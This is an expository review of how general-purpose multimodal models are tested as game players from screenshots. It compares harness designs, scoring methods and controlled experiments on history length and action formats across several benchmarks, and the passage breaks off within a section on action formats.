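# Testing general-purpose multimodal models as game players from screenshots: setup choices and what untrained baselines can show

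## How a model plays a game from screenshots

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Studies of game play often call it a vision-language model, or VLM. Examples include the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. Developers build these models for general use, such as answering questions and writing code, rather than for any one video game, but a tester can make them play through a program called a harness. The harness sends the model a screenshot and some instructions, and the model replies with an action in words. The harness then carries out that action in the game and sends a new screenshot.

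Researchers run such tests partly to learn how well a model uses what is on a screen to decide what to do next, which a quiz about still pictures does not measure. The tests also provide an untrained baseline, the score of a general-purpose model without added training for game play, which researchers can compare with the scores of agents that have had that training. For both purposes, the score depends on both the model and the harness, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the harness did.

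Games were used to test learning agents well before language models could process images. In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, a common software interface to Atari 2600 games, and in 2015 Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Those agents learned each game through long practice. In *Atari-GPT* (2024), Waytowich and colleagues ran an early test of general-purpose multimodal models as Atari players. In *AtariBench* (2026), Fu, Huo and colleagues credit that work with showing initial feasibility and extend the idea to 20 games with a standard harness and repeated runs. The models have improved a great deal since 2024. In *Game2Player* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues assembled PlayerBench, a set of 50 browser games. The best general-purpose model earned 62.7% of the available partial credit, against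 69.4% for people new to the games, although the games paused for the model but not for the people.

### The play loop

Harnesses differ in detail but share one cycle. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, a test suite of 34 browser games, break it into eight operations:

1. Capture a screenshot of the game.
2. Pause the game, if the test uses paused play.
3. Send the prompt and the screenshot to the model and wait for its reply.
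4. Resume the game.
5. Parse the reply into an action that the computer can execute.
6. Execute the action.
7. Read the state of the game.
8. Update the score, and check whether to stop or reset.

A step consists of one call to the model and the execution of its reply. The model retains nothing between calls, so it can use information about earlier play only if the harness includes that information in the prompt.

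Pausing matters because models are slow compared with the pace of action games. In the Atari shooter *Assault*, an enemy projectile can appear and hit the player within about 0.2 seconds, while one model that Ouyang and colleagues tested needed at least 5.5 seconds per step. All the main test suites therefore pause the game by default, so reaction speed affects the score only in real-time play.

The model's reply is text, so the harness has to parse it. The action space defines which actions the model may choose and how it must write them. Some harnesses accept keyboard and mouse commands, such as pressing a given key or clicking at given coordinates. Others accept semantic actions, where the model names a game command such as "jump" and the harness looks up the corresponding key in a fixed table. The GameWorld harness offers both.

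A reply can also fail to parse because the model wrote prose with no action in it, reached its output limit before finishing, or named an action the game does not allow. The AtariBench harness then substitutes "do nothing", the GameWorld harness ignores the invalid action, and the PlayerBench harness counts the call against the step budget. This has little effect on most models. Invalid actions averaged 0.8% across the 18 combinations of model and interface in GameWorld, but GLM-4.6V reached 8.3%, so part of its low score may reflect formatting rather than play.

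How much game time passes before the next screenshot is an easily overlooked setup choice. In GameWorld, each action runs for a fixed time, usually 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. In PlayerBench, a key press lasts 0.05 seconds unless the model specifies a longer time, up to 10 seconds. In AtariBench, a reply contains one to ten actions of 0.1 seconds each, and the harness executes them all before it calls the model again. A model that uses all ten therefore plays for a full second without a new screenshot.

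### The game as a partly observed process

The same loop can be written mathematically. Let $s_t$ be the hidden state of the game at step $t$, which consists of every position, speed, timer and face-down card that the game program stores. The model receives the screenshot $o_t$, which shows part of that state, but never $s_t$ itself. The model then chooses an action $a_t$, the game moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the harness captures the next screenshot $o_{t+1}$.

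Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, write the input to the model as a triple:

$$I_t = (p,\; o_t,\; h_t)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt text with information about the game, $o_t$ is the current frame, and $h_t$ is the history, which contains the screenshots and actions from the last $k$ steps. When $k = 0$, the model receives the current frame without any history. The model outputs a pair $(r_t, a_t)$, where $r_t$ is its reasoning in words and $a_t$ is an action.

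The input includes a history because a single frame leaves out information. A still from *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, shows the ball's position but not its direction, while two consecutive frames show both. The history has two parts that a tester can set separately. The frame history consists of past screenshots, and the text history records past actions, notes and feedback in words. The two are easy to confuse in published descriptions. For example, Varghese and colleagues include past frames in their formula but describe the history in their prompt as textual. Controlled experiments show that a longer history does not reliably help.

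### One prompt and one reply

Jiang and colleagues publish the layout of the PlayerBench prompt, which is typical of current harnesses. It contains, in order:

- a fixed opening, the same for every game;
- the rules of the game;
- the model's role and the controls, with an account of what each key and mouse action does;
- the task instruction;
- the output format, which limits the model to the controls that the game allows and asks for a note, one short sentence on why it chose the action;
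- the previous steps, each with its number, note and action, and for the last six steps the screenshot as well;
- the current screenshot, followed by a request for the next action.

In *Alfonzo's Bowling Challenge*, one of the 50 games, one task is to destroy forty bricks with a ball steered by the arrow keys. At step 61, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, receives the notes and actions from steps 11 to 60 and the seven most recent screenshots, from steps 55 to 61. A proprietary model that the tester accesses over the internet receives the same screenshots, but the notes and actions from all sixty earlier steps. This difference in text history matters when comparing the two groups.

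The model replies with a short structured command. For this game, the command might give the action "press key", the left arrow as the key, a duration of half a second, and a one-sentence note that the ball must swing left to reach the remaining bricks. If the tester has turned on the model's thinking mode, the model writes out longer reasoning before the command, but the harness does not copy that reasoning into later prompts. The prompt at step 21 therefore includes only as much of a plan from step 20 as the note and the action convey. Replies are limited to 512 tokens (word fragments) with thinking off and 32,768 with thinking on.

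The AtariBench prompt includes a history of the three most recent turns, plus the last three in which the score changed or the player lost a life, so the model can still see an informative event after many uneventful turns. For each turn, the prompt shows the starting frame, the list of actions, and one resulting frame per action. It also includes a short message whenever the player gained or lost points or lost a life. The whole prompt is about 5,000 tokens.

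### What "zero-shot" leaves open

Researchers call these tests zero-shot when the tester has given the model no demonstrations of the games and no training on them. A zero-shot prompt may still explain a good deal about the game. PlayerBench and GameWorld prompts include the rules and controls. AtariBench prompts add planning guidelines, which run to about 500 tokens for the angling game *Fishing Derby*. AtariBench's reward clips also give the model examples of successful play, but these come from its own current run.

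PlaySuite, the collection of 5,734 games that Varghese and colleagues built, gives the model less information than PlayerBench does. Its standard prompt gives the title, the genre and whatever description or controls the game's developer published. Where the developer listed no controls, the model has to work them out from the screen and a list of common defaults, such as "a" and "d" for left and right. The prompt also contains general advice to click on "Start" in a menu and to change the action if the screen has stopped changing. A zero-shot score on PlaySuite therefore partly measures whether the model can find the controls, unlike a score on PlayerBench, which supplies a manual.

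The term also does not rule out earlier exposure to a game. GameWorld includes *Tetris*, *Pac-Man*, *Minesweeper* and *Wordle*. People have written many guides to these games, and a model may have learned from those guides, or from the games' source code, during its original training. Varghese and colleagues chose games by independent developers to make it less likely that models had memorised walkthroughs, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule this out because the games and their descriptions are public.

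### Progress, success and game score

Most of these tests report two numbers. Success is the share of tasks that the model completed. Progress is partial credit for how far it advanced each task. In GameWorld every task has a starting score $b$ and a target score $\tau$, and the progress of a run is

$$\text{progress} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{q^{\max} - b}{\tau - b}\right)$$

where $q^{\max}$ is the best score that the run reached and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a task asks for 20 coins from a start of zero and the player's best is 14, progress is 0.7. Because the formula takes the best value, a later setback does not lower it. If the player loses all lives, the harness resets the game and play continues within the same budget of 100 actions, with the earlier best preserved.

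Progress and success scores can differ widely. In one GameWorld run on a *Minecraft* clone, the model gathered 90% of the required resource before running out of steps, which counts as 0.9 progress and a failure. Across the whole suite, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the top-ranked general-purpose model in the original comparison, had 41.9% progress and 21.2% success.

PlayerBench uses the same two measures, but each task has its own progress function, tied to milestones of ordinary play. In one mining game, for example, progress rises with every delivery of iron, and success requires buying a particular drill. The suite's overall progress score averages all games equally. Because task designers choose the milestones, 50% progress in one game may not represent the same achievement as 50% in another.

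AtariBench uses raw game score, the number of points the game itself awards. The scale differs from game to game. With one prompt and low thinking effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in *Breakout*, 225 in *Air Raid* and −8.4 in *Fishing Derby*. Averaging these scores across games would be meaningless, so Fu and colleagues rank the models within each game and average the ranks. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between models, but the paper also publishes the raw scores, which do.

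Run length affects raw scores too. If a run ends when the player dies, a cautious player gets more time to score. Fu and colleagues instead give every run 30 seconds of game time and restart the game immediately if it ends early. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced the standard deviation of scores across runs from 36.3 to 13.7 points in *Demon Attack* and from 106.6 to 86.6 in *Phoenix*.

### Scoring from game state and by a model judge

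The more exact way to establish what happened in a game is to read it from the game's memory. For GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues added code to each of the 34 games to expose variables such as lives, coins and level, 233 in total. Their evaluator computes progress and success from these values after every step, so the same play always gets the same score. AtariBench scores are also of this kind, since the Arcade Learning Environment reports the reward directly.

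Errors are still possible because the code that reads the state can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues had an AI coding agent adapt existing web games and write the scoring functions. When they audited 145 tasks from 20 games in their wider collection, 72% were correct when one model built them and 94% when a stronger model did. In a version of *There Is No Game* built without feedback from test players, the agent attached its code to game events before some of the variables existed. As a result, progress stuck at 0.9 and all nine of that game's tasks were faulty. Human reviewers checked all 287 PlayerBench tasks and found no such errors, which is the stronger reason to trust that suite's scores.

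Writing this code for thousands of games is a great deal of work. PlaySuite uses a model judge instead. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, receives a video of the run at one frame per second, with some information about the game, and outputs a list of events that are visible in it. A fixed rule then turns the list into a score from 0 to 4, taking the highest level whose condition holds:

- 4 (completed): a victory or completion screen;
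- 3 (substantial): a completed objective or checkpoint, or both a new area and a rise in the score;
- 2 (partial): a new area or a rise in the score;
- 1 (minimal): clear signs that the player controls the game, with at least two distinct interactions;
- 0 (none): none of these.

The levels are ordered categories, so a mean level of 2 does not imply that a model finished half of its games. Collecting a single coin can be enough to reach level 2 if the counter on the screen goes up.

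To check the judge, Varghese and colleagues had six people rate 60 gameplay videos without knowing which model had played. The judge's rating was within one level of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, and two humans were within one level of each other in 93.0%. By this measure, the judge agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other, but the measure is lenient on a five-level scale. Two raters who picked levels at random, with equal chances, would be within one level of each other 52% of the time, and raters who mostly use the bottom of the scale would be so more often. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.624 among the humans and 0.605 with the judge included. This moderate agreement supports broad comparisons over thousands of games better than a judgment about any single run.

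Agreement with human ratings also depends on which model is the judge. A larger Qwen model came within one level of the human ratings in 91.6% of comparisons, but Gemma-4-31B did so in only 77.3%, even though it is more than three times the size of the default judge.

### The four main test suites

The suites differ in where their games come from. Fu and colleagues picked fast Atari games in which the player must follow motion and whose rules a person can grasp from a 30-second clip. GameWorld covers five genres, from endless runners to puzzles and simulations. PlayerBench holds out 50 of the 568 games that Jiang and colleagues collected from web portals, and its tasks range in difficulty from easy (98 tasks) to very hard (17 tasks). PlaySuite takes 5,630 games from the portal itch.io and 104 from PyWeek, a Python game-writing contest, all with a community rating above 3 out of 5.

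| Suite | Games and runs | Default history | Action interface | Clock | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtariBench | 20 Atari games; 30-second runs on ten seeds | Three most recent turns and three recent turns with a reward or a lost life | One to ten named actions per reply | Paused | Raw game score |
| GameWorld | 34 browser games, 170 tasks; up to 100 actions | Rolling record of recent rounds, with screenshots, reasoning and actions | One keyboard or mouse command, or one semantic action | Paused; separate real-time version | Progress and success from game state |
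| PlayerBench | 50 browser games, 287 tasks; one attempt of up to 100 steps | Six screenshots; text of 50 steps for open-weight models, all steps for proprietary ones | One keyboard or mouse action, which may be a timed key sequence | Paused | Progress and success from game state |
| PlaySuite | 5,734 games; about five minutes of game time each | No single default; main results for none and for three past interactions | Keyboard and mouse commands | Paused | Model judge, 0 to 4 |

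The action interface can limit which games a suite includes. The PlaySuite harness cannot drag objects with the mouse, so Varghese and colleagues left out 72 games in which dragging was the only listed control. Similar action budgets can also cover different amounts of game time. A hundred actions in GameWorld cover roughly 20 to 50 seconds at the usual durations, while about a hundred steps on an itch.io game in PlaySuite cover 300 seconds, with three seconds of play between decisions. An AtariBench run lasts 30 seconds and allows up to 300 actions.

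## Controlled experiments on how many past screenshots to show

In ablations, adding a short history of screenshots to the prompt has brought small or mixed gains, and a very long one has often lowered the score. This is despite the fact that earlier screenshots can show information missing from the current frame, which should help a model play.

### What earlier frames can reveal

Motion is the clearest example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the positions of an object in two frames taken $\Delta t$ seconds apart. If the object moved in a straight line at a steady speed, its velocity is

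$$v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\Delta t}$$

An Atari frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. Suppose that in one frame of *Breakout* the ball is 40 pixels from the left edge and 100 from the top, and that 0.1 seconds later it is 46 from the left and 106 from the top. It is moving right at (46 − 40)/0.1 = 60 pixels per second, and down at the same speed. If the paddle slides along a line 190 pixels from the top, the ball will reach that line in (190 − 106)/60 = 1.4 seconds, at 46 + 60 × 1.4 = 130 pixels from the left. A model that works this out can start moving the paddle at once.

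A model cannot tell from the second frame alone where the paddle should go. If the ball is falling to the left at the same speed, it will bounce off the left edge and reach the paddle's line at 38 pixels, on the other side of the screen. The ball could also be rising towards the bricks.

More than two frames can be useful, because small errors in reading positions have large effects when frames are close together. If the model misplaces the ball by one pixel in opposite directions in two frames 0.1 seconds apart, its estimate of the horizontal speed is off by 2/0.1 = 20 pixels per second. Over 1.4 seconds, this shifts the predicted landing point by 28 pixels. With frames 0.5 seconds apart, the same misreading shifts it by less than 6. A third frame also shows whether the speed is changing, as it does when a character jumps and falls.

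Past frames show an object's motion only if it travels in a roughly straight line between them, so the calculation fails when the frames are too far apart. A ball moving sideways at 60 pixels per second travels 180 pixels in three seconds, which is more than the width of the screen, so it must bounce. If it starts at 46 and moves right, it hits the right edge and is back at 94 three seconds later, moving left. The formula gives (94 − 46)/3 = 16 pixels per second to the right, so both the speed and the direction are wrong.

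Past screenshots can also show what the player's own actions did. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes *Matchstick Rotation* among its 17 visual tasks. The model moves a matchstick with numerical commands, and the prompt does not state their scale. If a command of 10 shifts the stick by 25 pixels, each unit equals 2.5 pixels, but the model can learn this only by comparing the frames before and after the command.

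Some games hide information after showing it. The PlayerBench games *Memory Match* and *Simon Sequence*, as their names suggest, depend on remembering earlier screens. Jiang and colleagues compared four general-purpose models, and the best one completed every task in both games. It had up to six past screenshots and notes on earlier steps.

### What one unit of history contains

Testers usually give history length as a number of turns, rounds, steps or interactions, but the same number can represent very different amounts of information.

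| Suite | One unit of history | Game time between screenshots | Lengths compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtariBench | A clip: the starting frame, the actions, and one frame per action | 0.1 seconds | Three recent clips and up to three reward clips, or the whole run |
| GameWorld | A round: prompt, screenshot, reasoning and action | Usually 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | 0, 1 or 2 rounds |
| PlayerBench | A step: note and action, with a screenshot for the latest steps only | As long as the action lasts, from 0.05 to 10 seconds | 2 or 6 past screenshots; text of 6, 50 or all steps |
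| PlaySuite | An interaction, apparently recorded in words only | 3 seconds; a faster version uses a third of a second | 0, 3, 5 or 10 interactions |

An AtariBench clip contains 2 to 11 frames, because a reply can contain up to ten actions. Three clips can therefore hold up to 33 frames and cover three seconds of play, but they usually hold fewer frames. In the runs that Fu and colleagues used to estimate costs, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 140 calls per 30-second run (27,938 calls over 200 runs), with a little over two actions per call. Three clips thus typically contained nine or ten frames and covered about two thirds of a second.

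Three steps of PlayerBench history, by contrast, contain three screenshots, which may be 0.05 seconds apart if the model tapped a key each time, or several seconds apart if it held a key down. The model can therefore estimate velocity only if it also accounts for how long each action lasted.

For PlaySuite, Varghese and colleagues include past frames in their formula but call the history textual. The prompt templates in their appendix support the textual description, because they have a slot for text history, which one template labels "Previous actions", and no place for earlier images. The prompt advises the model to change its action when the screen has stopped changing, but to follow this advice the model would have to rely on any description of earlier screens in the text. The PlaySuite results are therefore best read as evidence about text history.

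### Short histories against full transcripts

AtariBench has the largest difference in history length. It compares a default prompt of about 5,000 tokens with a full transcript in chat format. The transcript starts with the instructions and the first frame, then adds every model reply and resulting frame, with notices of points and lost lives. It can exceed 100,000 tokens by the end of a 30-second run. If it grows steadily, the model processes about ten times as many input tokens over the run as with the default prompt.

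Fu and colleagues compared the two formats using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on *Air Raid*, *Pac-Man* and *Phoenix*. The full transcript usually did not improve the score, even though it contained everything the player had seen and done.

The clearest failure was in *Breakout*. With the full transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off replied with only "do nothing" actions in 48.8% of turns in the second half of its runs, compared with 0.7% with the short history. Both figures are averages over ten runs. The other two Gemini models also did this at times, even though the harness kept sending them new frames and feedback.

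Doing nothing is particularly harmful in *Breakout*, because after losing a ball the player has to press a button to serve the next one, and the screen hardly changes until then. Each idle turn also adds another example of doing nothing to the transcript, which may make the next idle reply more likely. In the short history, an idle turn drops out after three more turns, while the clip of the lost life can stay.

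However, the two formats differ in more than length. The short history is selected to favour informative events, and it puts recent and older play under separate headings. The full transcript includes the model's earlier replies as its own turns in a conversation. The 48.8% figure could therefore come from the length, the lack of selection or the conversational format. The comparison also has no condition without history, so we cannot tell whether three clips are better than none.

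Wang and colleagues tested more history lengths and kept the format fixed. They used four tasks: finding a way through a two-dimensional maze, solving a sliding-block puzzle, moving a simulated robot arm to a target, and *Matchstick Rotation*. The model saw only the current turn, the last two turns, the last four or the whole episode, which lasts at most 20 or 30 steps depending on task and difficulty. Each past turn included the image, the action and a short text message on the action's effect, such as a note that a move was invalid. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V.

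Success generally rose as the history grew to about four turns, then fell when the model received the whole episode. A whole episode was only 20 or 30 turns, well within what these models can accept as input, which makes it harder to attribute the AtariBench result only to the extreme length of the prompt.

There were exceptions to this pattern. GPT-5 did well with longer histories in *Matchstick Rotation*, where the early turns help establish the scale of the commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro did steadily worse with more history in the sliding-block puzzle, where the current image already shows every block's position. These two results fit the idea that history helps when the current frame leaves something out. But Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited from more history in the two-dimensional maze, which is also fully visible in every frame. A record of failed moves may have helped in the maze, although the same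 kind of record was available in the puzzle.

Some of these differences may also be chance. VisGym's standard test has 70 episodes per task and setting, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The overall rise and fall across tasks and models is more reliable than the curve for any one model on a single task.

Unlike moving objects in action games, a maze or a sliding block in these tasks stays still until the model acts, so a second frame gives no information about speed. The gains from short histories in VisGym probably come from information about past actions, and they provide little evidence about whether models can use past frames to track moving objects.

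### A few recent steps against none

GameWorld comes closer to testing the velocity argument because its history includes closely spaced screenshots and many of its games involve fast motion. Ouyang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-235B on all 34 games with zero, one and two rounds of history, once with semantic actions and once with keyboard and mouse commands.

| Rounds of history | Progress, semantic actions | Progress, keyboard and mouse | Input tokens, semantic / keyboard and mouse | Seconds per step, semantic / keyboard and mouse |
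|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.3% | 1,278 / 1,891 | 5.5 / 7.2 |
| 1 | 30.1% | 29.0% | 2,171 / 3,771 | 6.8 / 10.1 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 28.7% | 3,052 / 5,627 | 8.6 / 12.8 |

Going from zero rounds to one raised progress by 0.1 points with semantic actions and lowered it by 1.3 with keyboard and mouse commands. Progress should have risen clearly if a second frame let the model work out where things were moving. The 0.6-point gain from two rounds is about as large as the usual variation between repeated runs of this model. The 1.6-point loss is larger than that variation, but still small.

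The result shows that adding the missing information to the prompt was not enough to improve this model's play overall. Past frames may still be useful for judging motion. The average covers puzzles such as *2048* and *Wordle*, in which nothing moves between turns, and losses in some games could cancel out gains in others. The model may also fail to extract the motion from the frames, since models often misjudge the direction of a moving object even when they are asked about it and given consecutive frames.

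Ouyang and colleagues attribute the different trends for the two interfaces to the content of the history. A past semantic action such as "jump" retains its meaning, while a key press or a pair of coordinates is hard to interpret later. The amount of text in the history may also have contributed. Each round adds about 890 tokens with semantic actions and about 1,870 with keyboard and mouse commands. If the screenshots take up the same number of tokens in both cases, the keyboard-and-mouse history contains roughly 1,000 more tokens of text per round.

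History also makes the model slower, which matters only in real-time play. Two rounds of history increased the time per step by 56% with semantic actions and by 78% with keyboard and mouse commands.

PlaySuite has the broadest comparison, with 14 open-weight models. Varghese and colleagues tested four history lengths on the 104 PyWeek games and on a subset of 200 itch.io games. The scores below are averages over the models on the suite's 0-to-4 scale.

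| Past interactions | PyWeek | itch.io subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.946 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.793 | 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.511 |

On both sets of games, the models did best with no history. Including three past interactions lowered the average by 18% on PyWeek and 12% on the itch.io subset, and including ten lowered it by 22% and 17%. With three interactions, the average fell in all eight genres for which the paper gives figures. On itch.io, the loss was smallest in action games, from 0.620 to 0.591, and largest in strategy games, from 0.858 to 0.704. If history mainly helped with planning, one might expect strategy games to lose the least.

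The effect of history varied more between models than the averages suggest. Across all 5,630 itch.io games, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 0.82 without history to 0.41 with three interactions, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell from 0.67 to 0.27. Gemma-4-26B's score rose from 0.71 to 1.02, the highest of any model in either condition. On itch.io, nine models did worse with history, four did better and one stayed level. On PyWeek, eleven did worse and three did better.

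History length changes the ranking of the models. Without history, Qwen3-Omni-30B is the best model on itch.io and Gemma-4-26B is joint third, but with three past interactions Gemma-4-26B is first by a wide margin. The setting without history has the best average, but comparing models only in that setting would miss the best result in the study.

Newer models seem to handle past screenshots better. The four models whose technical reports date from 2026 (two Gemma 4 models, EvoCUA and GUI-Owl-1.5) all improved or stayed level on itch.io. Only one of the ten older models, OpenCUA, improved, by 0.04. The models also differ in size, training and prompt format, so age may not be the cause, but the pattern is a reason not to apply the average result to current frontier models.

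The PlaySuite prompt's instruction never to repeat an action more than twice without clear progress may contribute to the losses. A model without history can hardly follow this instruction because it does not know what it did before, but a model with history can, and it may then stop running right in a platform game when it should continue. If so, some of the loss comes from combining history with this instruction rather than from history itself.

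The interval between decisions does not appear to explain the losses. When Varghese and colleagues repeated the PyWeek test with three decisions per second, the average was still higher without history, by 0.214 points compared with 0.165 at one decision every three seconds. The change in the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. The effects of history on individual models were also strongly correlated between the two speeds (0.96), so a model's response to history seems fairly stable. However, because the history probably contained no images, this test does not show whether closely spaced frames would have helped.

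### Varying screenshots and text separately

Most of these experiments change the past images and the text together, or change only the text. Jiang and colleagues varied both on PlayerBench, with two models and four settings. The counts exclude the current screenshot, which is always shown.

| Text history | Past screenshots | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: progress / success | Qwen3.8-Flash: progress / success |
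|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 6 | 39.5% / 23.3% | 45.1% / 24.7% |
| 6 steps | 6 | 42.4% / 22.0% | 38.9% / 19.5% |
| 50 steps | 2 | 46.0% / 26.5% | 44.0% / 25.1% |
| 6 steps | 2 | 42.4% / 23.7% | 38.3% / 20.6% |

Comparing the first and third rows suggests that showing fewer images raised DeepSeek's progress by 6.5 points and made little difference to Qwen. But the text history also changes between those rows, from all steps to the last 50. The text history is the same in both settings for the first 50 steps of a run and differs after that, up to the limit of 100 steps.

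Only the second and fourth rows differ solely in the number of past screenshots, which falls from six to two while the text history stays at six steps. Progress stays at 42.4% for DeepSeek and drops from 38.9% to 38.3% for Qwen, so the four extra screenshots made almost no difference. If the same is true with a longer text history, DeepSeek's gain came from removing old text rather than old images. A run with 50 steps of text and six screenshots would show whether it is, but the four settings don't include one.

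The length of the text history seems to matter more, with a different effect on each model. Qwen scored about six points higher with 50 steps or all steps of text than with six steps. DeepSeek did best with 50 steps and worst with all of them. Each setting had only one run per task, and the agents that Jiang and colleagues trained had standard deviations of up to 2.5 points between runs on this suite. At that level of noise, a six-point difference is suggestive, but a difference of two or three points is not. The study also compares only two past screenshots with six, and has no setting without any.

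Some testers leave out past images. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had models steer a simulated human body through indoor scenes, one half-second movement at a time, to find an object and sit on it. The standard prompt contains the current view and a text record of what the model saw, thought and did in recent steps. The best of nine models succeeded in 16.8% of episodes. The models could usually recognise the target, but often could not tell whether they had reached it or whether they had walked into something. Comparing the current view with the previous one could in principle help with both problems.

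Siyao and colleagues also found that spatial reasoning got worse as the record of an episode grew. For example, a model's output might include a false claim that it had reached a distant object. They added a second check, with a short prompt, to review each proposed movement before the body carried it out. They still used the long text history for planning.

A compromise is to add a small, fixed number of images. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test on simulated drone missions, supplies the three most recent images, including the current one, and the list of past actions. It reserves only five missions for testing such choices, the easiest of ten in a single environment. With three runs per mission, one more success changes the success rate by nearly 7 percentage points, so a test of this size could detect only a large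 effect of the number of images.

### Old frames mistaken for the present

Fu and colleagues found more direct evidence that past frames can mislead a model. In one run of *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as being to the right of the chicken. The car had been there in earlier frames but had crossed to the left by the current one. When the researchers removed the history and asked again, the model no longer made the mistake.

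To find out whether this was common, they collected cases from AtariBench runs in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had misstated where things were on the screen. Of these, 28 were suitable for the analysis. The researchers sent each prompt to the model again in two versions, one with the complete original input and one with only the current frame, the game instructions and the task. The second version left out past images and the accompanying text on actions and rewards.

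With the complete input, the model made a spatial error again in 11 of the 28 cases (39.3%). With the current frame only, it made one in 3 cases (10.7%). The published odds ratio of 0.20 makes it possible to reconstruct how the cases overlap:

| | Error with current frame only | No error with current frame only |
|---|---|---|
| Error with complete history | 1 | 10 |
| No error with complete history | 2 | 15 |

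The significance test uses only the 12 cases in which the two versions gave different results. If history made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{0} + \binom{12}{1} + \binom{12}{2}}{2^{12}} = \frac{158}{4096} \approx 0.0386$$

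The result is barely statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. If one of the ten cases had gone the other way, the split would have been 9 to 3 and the p-value about 0.15.

The comparison between the two versions matters more than the fall from 28 original errors to 3, because asking again with the same complete input removed 17 errors. Many of the original mistakes were therefore partly due to chance. Removing the history prevented a net eight more errors.

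The test gives good reason to think that history can interfere with reading the current screen, but it does not show that a model would play better without history. All 28 cases began as errors that a model made with the history present. Cases in which history had prevented an error could not enter the sample, so the test cannot compare the harm with the benefit. It also counts only statements about where things are now, such as whether one object is to the left of another. It leaves out the direction of motion and predictions about the future, for which past frames are most useful.

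### Why more history can lower the score

One explanation that fits the *Freeway* case is that models treat old frames as current. This can happen with only a few past images. It should be most harmful in fast games, where an object's position a second ago is a poor guide to its position now. But it cannot explain the losses in PlaySuite if the history there is only text, unless the text describes earlier screens in enough detail to cause the same mistake.

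Models may instead be copying their own past actions. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so ten replies of "do nothing" make an eleventh more likely. The idle turns in *Breakout* fit this explanation closely, as do the repeated moves in VisGym, where models given the full history often kept rotating an object by the same angle or pushing it in the same direction. However, Wang and colleagues did not count how often this happened with shorter histories, so they do not show that the history caused it. Models could also copy past actions from a history without images. A related failure, more common among weaker models, is acting on old text that the current frame contradicts.

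A long prompt may also dilute the model's attention. Near the end of an AtariBench run, the full transcript contains about 300 frames, only one of which shows the current state of the game. This could help explain why models do badly with full transcripts. The explanation is less convincing for GameWorld, where keyboard-and-mouse play became slightly worse even though the prompt was under 4,000 tokens, or for PlaySuite, where adding only three past interactions made most models do worse.

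Further ablations could distinguish between these explanations. If models copy their own actions, deleting the record of past actions while keeping the frames should reduce the harm. If long prompts dilute attention, irrelevant padding should hurt performance as much as real history of the same length. If models confuse old frames with the current one, labeling the images more clearly should help. The AtariBench comparison cannot distinguish between them because the full transcript contains more frames, past actions and tokens than the short history.

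### When some history is worth including

Three of the studies tested models with and without history. In VisGym, including up to about four turns generally helped. In GameWorld, including one or two rounds had almost no effect with semantic actions and slightly hurt performance with keyboard and mouse commands. In PlaySuite, most models did better without history, although the best score came from a model that had it. These results best support including history in step-by-step tasks where models can learn from the outcomes of earlier moves, and omitting it for the older and smaller open-weight models in PlaySuite.

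PlayerBench's results support using a long text history for Qwen3.8-Flash, but give no reason to show six past screenshots instead of two. The results in AtariBench and VisGym support cutting off the history well before it covers the whole run. Methods that store old frames and retrieve them when needed also limit the prompt, but they change parts of the harness other than the number of images.

The safest way to measure an untrained baseline is to run each model with more than one history length. On PlayerBench, untrained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reaches 39.5% progress with the default history and 46.0% with a shorter one. Training on the default prompt format gives an agent practice in using the default history, which the untrained model lacks. If the tester reports only the default score, some of the apparent benefit of training may come from a history length that did not suit the untrained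 model.

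## Controlled experiments on actions and timing

A model that has worked out the right move still has to state it in a form the harness accepts and get it to the game in time. In experiments, named actions help a great deal in some games and hardly at all in others. Allowing several actions in one reply has rarely made a detectable difference. Pausing the game while the model computes its reply can change the scores enough to reverse the models' ranking.

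### One jump in five formats

In *OvO*, a platform game in GameWorld, the character runs and jumps past traps. Suppose the character is standing to the left of a pit and the model has correctly decided to jump across. How much the model still has to get right depends on the reply format. Only GameWorld includes *OvO*, so the other rows show how the same jump would work in the other suites' formats.

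| Format | Possible reply | What the model still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| GameWorld, semantic | "Jump right" | When to jump |
| GameWorld, keyboard and mouse | Up arrow and right arrow together | When to jump, and which keys to combine |
| PlayerBench | The jump keys, for 0.4 seconds | When to jump, which keys to press, and for how long |
| PlaySuite | The same, but the developer may not have listed the keys | All of the above, and sometimes which keys work at all |
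| AtariBench | Right, right, up-right, up-right, right | How many tenths of a second to run and to jump, with no new screenshot in between |

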